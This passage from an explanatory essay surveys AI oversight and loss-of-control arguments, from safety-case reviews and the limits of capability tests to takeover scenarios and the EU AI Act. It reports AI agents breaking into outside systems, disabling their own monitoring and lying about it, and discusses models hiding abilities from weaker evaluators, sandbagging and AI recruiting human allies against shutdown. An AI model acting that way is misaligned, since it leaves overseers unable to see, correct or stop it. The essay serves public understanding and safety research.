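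It can also be hard to tell when the margin is gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions.

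### The human oversight in DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has also made a *safety case* for a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on its limited abilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could act as stealthily as the most skilled people. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

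*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. The case's stealth requirement depends on the premise that employees under a company's normal oversight can't cause severe harm. If that is true, an AI system under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind said it supported the premise with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither in its paper, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees. They concluded that this was an intuitive analogy, so DeepMind had assumed that human oversight works without demonstrating it.

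They also gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. Both cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause enormous damage without any stealth, though they were accidents and so don't show what a saboteur could do. The coding experiment in which participants let most silent defects through is another reason to want evidence for the premise.

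The reviewers praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually clear and for releasing its tests. Their other criticisms were about the argument's scope. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" or say whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also gave no date or event after which the argument would no longer apply. That matters because the argument relies partly on the model not understanding its situation, and developers are working to improve that understanding to make models more useful to customers.

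### Distinctions an evaluator cannot see

DeepMind's argument depends on tests showing that a model lacks an ability. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't show this unless the model cooperates.

Imagine that an examiner who can't tell red from green is testing how well a candidate sees colour. The examiner has to accept the same answers for red cards as for green ones. A candidate who sees the difference can therefore hide this by giving both colours the same name. Nothing in the answers would distinguish this candidate from one who can't tell the colours apart.

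An examiner who can tell red from green can detect a candidate who can't. The examiner shows a red card and then a green one, and if the candidate gives the same answer both times, one answer is wrong. The candidate can't hide the weakness because that would require seeing the difference. A test can therefore reveal that a candidate sees less than the examiner, but it can't show that the candidate sees no more than the examiner does.

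Mahran states this generally. Let P(x) be what an evaluator perceives given input x. If P(x) = P(y), any judgement g based on that perception must be the same for both inputs, because g(P(x)) = g(P(y)). He derives the result about the candidates from this. He also describes an *echo test*, in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks identical to it. He proves that no other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about which distinctions a model can draw. Passing the test shows that a model has at least a certain ability to tell inputs apart, but puts no upper limit on that ability.

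So harder questions don't solve the problem if the same evaluator marks the answers. The evaluator has to notice differences it now misses, perhaps by working with others. An extra monitor helps only if it can tell apart some inputs that all the existing monitors confuse, so more copies of an AI reviewer can't catch a mistake they all make.

The proof is valid, but it generously assumes that the model knows how the evaluator perceives things and can imitate a weaker system without making a mistake. Mahran shows that a suitable set of answers exists, but says his theory doesn't cover the separate ability to work them out. The result is only about telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. Evaluators can also use tools to notice things they would otherwise miss. Someone who overlooks a bug when reading a program may see it when they run the program.

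If a model can't distinguish a test from real work, it must behave the same way in both, apart from chance. The test is then a fair sample of that kind of work, even if the model is disposed to deceive its testers. The test may not be a fair sample if the model can recognize it as a test, an ability called evaluation awareness.

### Looking inside the model

When a model's behaviour might mislead, researchers can examine its internal activity, an approach called *interpretability*. Anthropic's 43% figure came from this kind of work, so researchers can already find some signs of evaluation awareness without relying on what the model writes. In principle, they could also weaken the internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves worse.

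Interpretability is probably the best answer to Selsam in the long run, because it doesn't depend on fooling the model. But Mahran's argument also applies to interpretability tools. If a tool gives the same reading for two different internal states, it can't show that the more worrying one is absent. The search for human ideas in a chess network was least accurate in the deeper layers, which matter more to how well the network plays. Interpretability can therefore reveal signs of danger more easily than it can show that a system is safe.

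Another way to detect hidden ability is to make small random changes to a model's internal settings. Mahran cites published findings that this can expose deliberate underperformance. The changes would normally make a model worse at a task, so a model that improves has probably been holding back.

### Evidence from real use

AI companies can search records of what their models have done, much as regulators now test cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. After scanning about 141,000 records, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The scan had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about one in fifty, for signs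 of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These incidents happened during tests that were mistakenly connected to the open internet. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation, so the records don't show what it would have done if it had known the targets were real, but they are evidence of harm that no one had staged. The search was also limited because it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour and could find only misconduct that left a recognisable trace.

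People can also disagree about what a record means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that statement. Both could have contributed, since the faulty set-up gave the model access and the model then used it.

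Records of normal use are more reassuring about ordinary tasks than about new ones. A million uneventful office tasks are weak evidence of how a model would act with much greater powers, and a company can't collect records of the model using those powers without first granting them.

### Outside auditors

Companies that profit from a release have a reason to read ambiguous evidence favourably, so many people want outsiders to judge it. METR has tried several arrangements for this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from agents used inside the companies. In its June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that regularly assessing a whole company was much more promising than judging a single model at release. This makes sense, because a model can do damage inside a company before the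 public uses it.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six staff from METR, a third-party evaluator, nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

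*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees. Giving up the veto answers part of the complaint, but Anthropic could still dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

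Independence alone wouldn't improve the tests, because an auditor who uses the company's own tests will miss what the company misses. Auditors can bring different methods, or question staff about their work in comprehension audits. But Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. She therefore argues that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists don't have to rely on the investigators' judgement.

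Outside scientists have difficulty checking a safety assessment when the evidence is commercially valuable. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove material that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. But much of the material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outside scientists had to trust METR's judgement on the points where they might have disagreed.

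## From being outmatched to losing control

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. An operator who can't check a system's work has not yet lost control of it. The argument that one leads to the other needs four premises:

1. AI systems become more capable than their operators at work that matters.
2. The operators can't tell whether the most important parts of that work are right.
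3. The systems pursue something other than what people intended, and have the means to act on it.
4. Nobody corrects the resulting errors before they become irreversible.

The first two premises are not enough. Both are true for the traveller with the translated lease, since his phone reads the language better than he does and he can't check the translation. He may sign a bad lease, but the phone has no goals of its own and can only show him text, and he can still hire a lawyer next week. Harm can also happen too fast for people to stop it when neither premise is true. Knight Capital's faulty trading program did its damage within an hour, though it was no cleverer than its programmers.

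Being unable to check an AI's work does make the other two premises more likely. An operator who can't recognise bad work may reward it in training, as some of the experiments with weak judges suggest, and will take longer to notice that something is wrong.

Suppose two people agree on a 90% chance that AI will outperform its operators at important work, and a 60% chance that the operators then won't be able to check its work. One of them thinks there is a 30% chance that such systems will have the wrong aims and the means to act on them, and a 30% chance that nobody will correct them in time. Multiplying the four figures gives about a 5% chance of losing control. The other person puts the last two figures at 70% each and gets 26%. More evidence about how badly people are outmatched would not settle their disagreement.

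### How the argument developed

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*).

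Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early. Gizmodo points out that he opens his paper by saying human survival depends on it. It also points out that people who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because people would have to judge whether the machine's instructions were right. If they couldn't, they would be relying on the machine's docility, which the instructions were supposed to secure.

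#### Gorillas and off switches

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem", according to Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. In Campanella's (2024) account, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and the physically weaker but more intelligent species came to dominate. In November, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likened human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (quoted in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

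The gorilla comparison shows that a species can be displaced without anyone hating it, as when people cleared forests for timber and farmland. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether people can control AI, because gorillas never designed people, tested early versions of them or decided which ones to release. Sinha (2026) argues more broadly in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the metaphors people use for AI distort their understanding and misdirect their concern.

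Russell's proposed solution is more useful than the comparison. He suggests building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which should make them more willing to defer. Suppose a household assistant estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing her 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points on average. If the assistant asks first and the owner always judges correctly, she approves the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 points on average. An assistant whose only goal is to serve her interests therefore has a reason to let her stop it.

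That reason depends on how well she can check. If a fraction e of her judgments are wrong, asking is worth 8 − 12e points. Once she is wrong more than a third of the time, not asking serves her better on average. So an operator's inability to check the work also weakens one of the proposed ways to keep the system's aims in line with hers.

#### Systems that learn to score well

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two scenarios as more realistic than the sudden AI attack people often imagine. In one, training makes AI very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure and much worse at pursuing the goals people really have. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and end up with a system that discourages people from reporting it. People notice such failures at first and improve the measure, but the system gradually becomes too complicated for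 them to repair without more AI, which is also trained on something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the other story, training produces some systems that seek influence. They do well in training because scoring well gets them used, which gives them influence. Testing whether a system seems well-behaved then favours systems that are good at seeming so. Christiano thought that anyone trying to find and remove them would need to understand more than the systems do, so the premise about checking matters here. The systems remain useful until a war, disaster or cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once.

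Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He saw some hope in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Six years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

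Christiano has become more worried. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In September he took a role at OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

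A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to test them against. They also depend heavily on his view that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, has perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace. Someone who thinks it is twenty years away could accept the rest of his reasoning and reach a far lower number.

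In his recent remarks, he explains more fully than in the 2019 essay why people might not correct errors in time. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his point that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people off against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI was the problem or the government was abusing its powers. Disagreement among the people who could shut the system down would make an off switch of little use.

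Theft of training methods could remove another way to correct course, which is slowing down AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which could take six to 12 months. Otherwise, a rival could steal the methods and pull ahead just as the companies slowed down for safety. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

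#### Near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet people invented contraception. They expect that a superintelligence would likewise want things that nobody chose. It would not need to hate people to kill them, because it could use the same land, energy and matter for something else.

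Yudkowsky and Soares add that people get only one try at controlling an AI system that could overpower them. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but their method eventually has to work on one that strong, and a failure then would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

The point about having one try is sound, which is also why tests of today's models reveal little about how stronger ones would act without constraints. The argument that unintended goals would lead to everyone's death is weaker. People invented contraception, but most still love their children, which evolution also selected for. Training might miss its target and still produce a system that cares enough about people to leave them alive and in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares think the range of goals that would lead to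 this outcome is far too small for it to be likely. Their near-certainty depends on how small that range is, which nobody has measured.

#### Losing control with no hostile system

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI system has plans of its own. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they have needed people to run them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and these people can strike, refuse orders or leave. As AI takes over this work, these institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if every AI system does just what its owner asks.

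People can lose control through steps that each look sensible. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI takes customers from companies that refuse to. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it listens more to the companies. The companies can use their money to influence the law and the news, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because many have had little need to tax their citizens and have given them little say in government.

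This version replaces the premise about wrong aims with a claim about institutions. Independent checks would also help less, because operators could verify every output and still take part in the shift. But the claim that institutions provide only for people they need is too simple. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions because they vote. Citizens could also vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this works only while votes still decide policy, so the dispute is partly about whether voters would act early enough.

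### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human direction. They view AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as a worldview and a prediction of the most likely course, and admit they can't be certain of it.

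Their main objection to the gorilla comparison is that it focuses on intelligence when what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have gained most of their power from technology. Since they can use AI too, a more intelligent machine does not automatically have more power than the people around it. This argument separates the claim that a system is more capable from the claim that it has the means to act, which the gorilla comparison treats as the same.

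Narayanan and Kapoor also think people have many ways to control AI besides giving it the right goals or reviewing every decision. *AI as Normal Technology* lists audits, monitoring, fail-safes, formal verification, circuit breakers and least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. Several of these work even if the operator doesn't understand the system. Circuit breakers on US stock exchanges, for example, normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, whatever the cause. But someone has to know beforehand which measurement signals danger, and the system must not be able to tamper with that measurement.

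Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be time to build such controls because organisations adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences. They had pointed to hospitals' trouble with tools that predict sepsis. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It replied that in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. In its view, the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and the ones who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

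In its 2025 reply, AI Futures also expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that controls would no longer be enough unless the AI also had the right goals. It accepts that progress will be continuous, but says that continuous progress can still be too fast to handle.

Narayanan has since said more about when his view would stop applying. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In September, commenting on Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, he predicted that AI could take over everything people can specify as a task and still leave them the hard-to-define work between tasks. He called this human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control". People needn't approve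 every step, but they need enough points to oversee the process.

He thinks that could break down if AI builds its successors in a closed loop, without people, and he would rather regulate this than limit computing power. He quotes a similar warning from OpenAI that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". So Narayanan and Christiano largely agree about which development would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and what would follow. Narayanan thinks bottlenecks outside the laboratory would keep even self-improving AI from quickly becoming superintelligent.

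The philosopher Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that beliefs about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of its speed and scale. Much of this dispute is about speed. People can develop controls by trial and error, as they did for aircraft, if the closed loop is decades away, but if it is a year away they will have to rely mostly on the controls they already have.

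### Directing experts one can't match

Another reply to the argument is that people have always depended on experts they couldn't match. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, a company's board can't redo its engineers' calculations, and few ministers could design a bridge or a vaccine. These people are outperformed and often can't check the experts' work, but they stay in charge.

They can do this because they don't face the expert alone. Surgeons have a strong incentive to be careful because they can be sued or lose their licence if they harm patients. A patient can ask another surgeon for a second opinion. Hospitals count deaths and infections, so people can spot poor work even if they couldn't say what went wrong. And because surgeons are human, patients know a good deal about what they want.

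Much of this applies to AI. Customers can sue a developer or switch to its competitor, insurers can refuse to cover a system with a bad record, and one company's model can be used to check another's for mistakes. When an AI system does a limited job with countable results, its operator may be better off than the patient, because the operator can test the system on a thousand old cases before trusting it with a new one.

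Incentives are a weaker safeguard. A court can't fine a model or send it to prison, so the law has to act on the company behind it. That works when the company could pay for the harm. But a company worth $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether it causes $20 billion or $2 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional reason to prevent the larger disaster. Regulators can require safety measures in advance, but then they need to know which measures work.

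Rival experts protect the customer only if they make different mistakes. Before the financial crisis of 2008, investors who couldn't value complicated mortgage securities relied on rating agencies paid by the sellers. The agencies competed, but they made similar optimistic assumptions about house prices. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. AI models can share mistakes in the same way.

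Human experts also disagree with their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and how several colleagues still working there then endorsed his concerns. An organisation staffed by copies of one model might have no such dissenters or thousands at once.

The analogy is weakest where delegation becomes hard to reverse. A hospital can dismiss a surgeon because there are other surgeons and the rest of the staff will keep working. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people handing their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from changing course. Human experts have occasionally been in that position. Armies have overthrown governments that couldn't do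 without them, which is why many countries divide command of their forces and keep the police separate.

People who can't check an expert's work can still keep control, as long as someone can measure the results, compare independent advice and replace the expert. But these conditions may not last, because they require spare human staff and duplicate systems, which companies can save money by cutting.

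### OpenAI's agent incidents

The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are a partial test of both sides. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* There may be others that OpenAI didn't find or chose not to publish. In one case, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), an agent broke into a portal for Australian health insurance data in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

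These cases support the premise that AI systems can do things nobody intended and have the means to do harm. They also give some support to the premise about late correction, because three months passed before the government learned that someone else's software had entered its systems. In that time, it could not have protected itself or anyone affected.

But people did find out, and nobody lost the ability to stop the agents. Even Selsam, who expects disaster, accepts that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks by groups of OpenAI's agents. Restricting an agent's internet access is an old-fashioned measure that doesn't require anyone to match the agent's skill. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would call for such measures, and the incidents suggest that the problem was more that OpenAI had neglected them than that they had failed.

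Two later cases are more troubling because they involved the controls themselves. On 20 October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

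Over-persistence would be less worrying than a lasting wish to escape oversight, but it would not make the behaviour harmless. An agent that removes a monitor because it is in the way leaves its operator just as unable to see what it is doing as one that removes it to avoid oversight. If the agents were overzealous, clearer instructions and training might be enough, but an agent with a hidden aim could learn to behave well until it had a better opportunity. In both cases, the operator can make monitoring safer by running it on machines that the agent can't change.

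### Maven and the strike on Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven, a Palantir system that applies AI to military intelligence and targeting. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One person reviewing 1,000 targets in sequence over those 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

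That figure indicates the pace, but not how long anyone spent on each target. Many people can review targets at the same time, and planners may have examined some of them before the war. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of human review would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. A large military could provide them if its commanders thought the review worth the people and the delay, so being outpaced is partly a choice about staffing and speed.

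One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The cause is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

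Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

If the press reports are right, people were capable of checking the target. A reviewer doesn't need to match an AI system's skill to compare a target with a recent photograph or a current map, and someone apparently raised a warning. The failure would then lie in how the organisation used its time and responded to its own staff. If the AI misread the evidence in a way that reviewers couldn't have noticed, the case would fit the argument for loss of control much better. Only a detailed account of the decision, including what the reviewers saw and how long they had, could settle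 which it was.

Nothing in these reports suggests that an AI system pursued an aim of its own, and commanders could have halted the strikes. But the strikes give reason to question the premise that people correct errors in time, because a strike can't be undone. A human can make every final decision and still let through an irreversible mistake. Competition makes such mistakes more likely, since an army may fear pausing to check if its enemy might not.

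Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their essay, so Maven doesn't refute their prediction that organisations will be slow to adopt AI where errors have serious consequences. But that is a large exclusion, and AI Futures had named armed forces among the users who matter most.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These include systems that help to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on asylum claims. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a system like Maven in war.

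The developer must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

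A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Overseers need some ability to check outputs to carry out these duties, though the text does not explicitly require them to be able to tell a right output from a wrong one. Someone can correctly interpret a credit score of 540 as a prediction of a high risk of default without knowing whether the prediction is sound. The power to override scores is worth little to that person, who has no basis for deciding which ones to override. Wiener's operator had the same difficulty, even with a working off switch. Awareness of automation bias is also only a modest safeguard, since training did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice.

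On a stricter reading of Article 14, oversight must be *effective*, so a system whose serious errors no available overseer could catch would break the law, however many people watched it. The developer would have to build in a way to check the work or keep the system out of high-risk uses. But the words "as appropriate and proportionate" give developers room to argue for less, and the Article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

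The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an actual check in its rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. People can compare two photographs without understanding the software, although they make mistakes. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers find the same faces hard to tell apart.

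Nothing similar exists for a credit score or a prediction about an asylum seeker, where the overseer has no second photograph to compare. A regulator could still ask the developer for evidence that oversight works, such as the share of planted errors that overseers find in the time they normally have.
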